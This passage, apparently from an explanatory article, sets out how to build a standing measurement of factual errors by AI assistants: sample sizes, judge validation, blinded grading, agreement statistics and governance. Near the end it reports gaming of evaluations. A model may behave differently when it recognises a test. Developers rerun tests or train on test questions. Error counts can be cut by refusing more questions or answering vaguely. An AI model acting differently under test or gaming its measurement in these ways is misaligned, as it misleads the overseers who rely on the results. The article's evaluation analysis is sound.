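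Checking a judge's accuracy requires reviewing the answers it accepted as well as those it rejected. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their judge, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers it rejected. Claude flagged only 3% of these as possibly right, so the judge was seldom too harsh. But the review could not show how many wrong answers the judge had accepted.

### How many claims to check

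If people check the claims and make no mistakes, the number they need is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point, *n* = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99/0.0025², or about 6,100 claims.

Relying on the automated judge alone would take more human work. To reach the same margin of error, researchers would have to test the judge on about 51,000 correct claims to measure its specificity precisely enough.

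Combining the judge with human checking reduces the number of claims people need to check. The judge sorts a very large number of claims into two groups, flagged and unflagged, and people check a random sample of each. The estimated overall error rate is the average of the two samples' error rates, weighted by each group's share of all claims. With the judge described above and a true rate of 1%, people would need to check about 800 flagged and 1,700 unflagged claims, fewer than half of the 6,100. The calculation is rough because they would find only three or four errors among the unflagged claims.

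All these numbers assume that errors are independent, but errors tend to cluster within articles. If errors within an article have a correlation of 0.05, checking 40 claims per article would nearly triple the number of claims needed, to about 18,000. Checking five per article would require about 7,300 claims from roughly 1,460 articles.

Detecting a change in the error rate takes far more work than estimating the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% between two rounds, researchers would need about 35,000 independent claims in each round. They should not report an improvement just because the measured rate has fallen by a fifth.

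### What a standing measurement would need

Most existing studies were one-off projects that used different definitions. A permanent programme could apply the same method to new text every few months. It should start from random samples of real output, because testers' questions differ from the ones people ask. The European broadcasters, for example, asked for a particular broadcaster's sources. Zhao and colleagues note that AI companies mostly study hallucination in artificial settings and that much less is known about errors in actual use. Anyone can sample published articles, but AI companies would have to supply samples of conversations, with users' consent and without personal details.

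Graders should also assess human-written text on the same subjects, without being told which texts are AI-written. The broadcasters' study lacked this comparison. Graders may still recognise AI text by its style. Asking them to guess, after grading each text, whether a person or an AI wrote it would show how well the blinding worked.

Each error needs a rating for severity, or a misspelled name will count as much as a wrong drug dose. The broadcasters' categories are a good starting point because they separate errors that could mislead a reader from harmless ones, and they include missing context. But a grader has to read the source as well as the text to judge what was left out. This takes the most labor, but without it a model could score well by omitting awkward facts.

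Two or more people should grade each claim, or at least a good share of the claims. The percentage of claims they agree on is a poor measure when errors are rare. Two graders who each marked 1% of claims as wrong at random would agree on about 98% of all claims. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When Kelly and colleagues had two AI judges sort failures by cause, the judges agreed on 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. They agreed less on vaguer questions, such as whether a wrong answer was a near miss. One judge found near misses in 40% of cases and the other in 32%.

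The programme has to test the models people use, both free and paid. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users one new model and many paying users another, which has a slider for how much effort it puts into a response. Effort can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score on Humanity's First Exam was 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting.

OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest effort setting, because the vast majority of use is at that setting, but runs its capability tests at the highest. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported the best score the model achieved at any effort setting. Readers can't use such a score to judge the answers most people get.

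Measurements also go out of date quickly. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash after Kelly and colleagues had used it to help select questions but before they began the main test. Repeating the test would keep the results current and show whether accuracy is improving, as long as the method stays the same. The BBC's method changed slightly between its two rounds, with fewer questions about fast-moving stories in the second. Each round should include some earlier questions alongside new ones. It should also ask some questions several times to detect inconsistent answers.

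Finally, the programme should report the errors it finds to the publishers and count how many they correct. Publishers corrected about 2% of the faulty newspaper stories that Maier followed up and 1.6% of the papers in the Lancet audit, but most of them probably did not know about the errors. If the programme sent publishers evidence of each error and gave them three months to respond, the count would show how willing they are to make corrections. An AI assistant has no corrections page, so the closest equivalent is to ask it the same question again and check whether the answer has changed.

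### Cost, control and tuning to the test

The workload is moderate for an industry but high for a university department. If two graders each spent ten minutes on every claim, checking 6,100 claims would take about 2,000 hours in total, roughly one person's working year. The combined method would reduce that to a little over 800 hours. Each assistant, language and type of text that needs its own estimate multiplies the total. Spotting missing context would take longer, because graders would have to read whole articles and their sources.

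No obvious candidate is well placed to run the programme alone. AI companies have the conversations but choose which results to publish. News organisations have skilled graders but are in dispute with AI companies over copyright and payment. Google's researchers ranked an OpenAI model first on their own benchmark, which suggests they did not design it to favour Google, but they chose the questions and used a Google model to grade the answers.

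An independent group, such as a consortium of universities, would be a better choice. AI companies and publishers could share the cost, as long as they had no say over the sample or whether the results were published. The group would also need to document its methods. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

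If the results mattered commercially, companies would try to improve their scores. Fortune describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest result. A company could also train its model on the test questions. To prevent this, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions, but outsiders cannot check the unpublished questions for mistakes. A standing programme could publish each round's new questions after the round ended and keep secret only the questions it reuses.

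A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. This is another reason to sample answers the assistant has already given users, since they involve no separate test to recognise. A company could prepare for such a sample only by making its ordinary answers score better.

A developer could reduce its model's error count in unhelpful ways, by making the model decline more questions or write more vaguely. A grader could not mark "Sleep may be affected by many factors" as wrong, for example. The programme would therefore have to report how many questions each assistant answered usefully as well as how many errors it made. Scoring that penalises wrong answers but gives nothing for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would deal with refusals. For vague answers, graders would have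 to judge whether the text answered the question.
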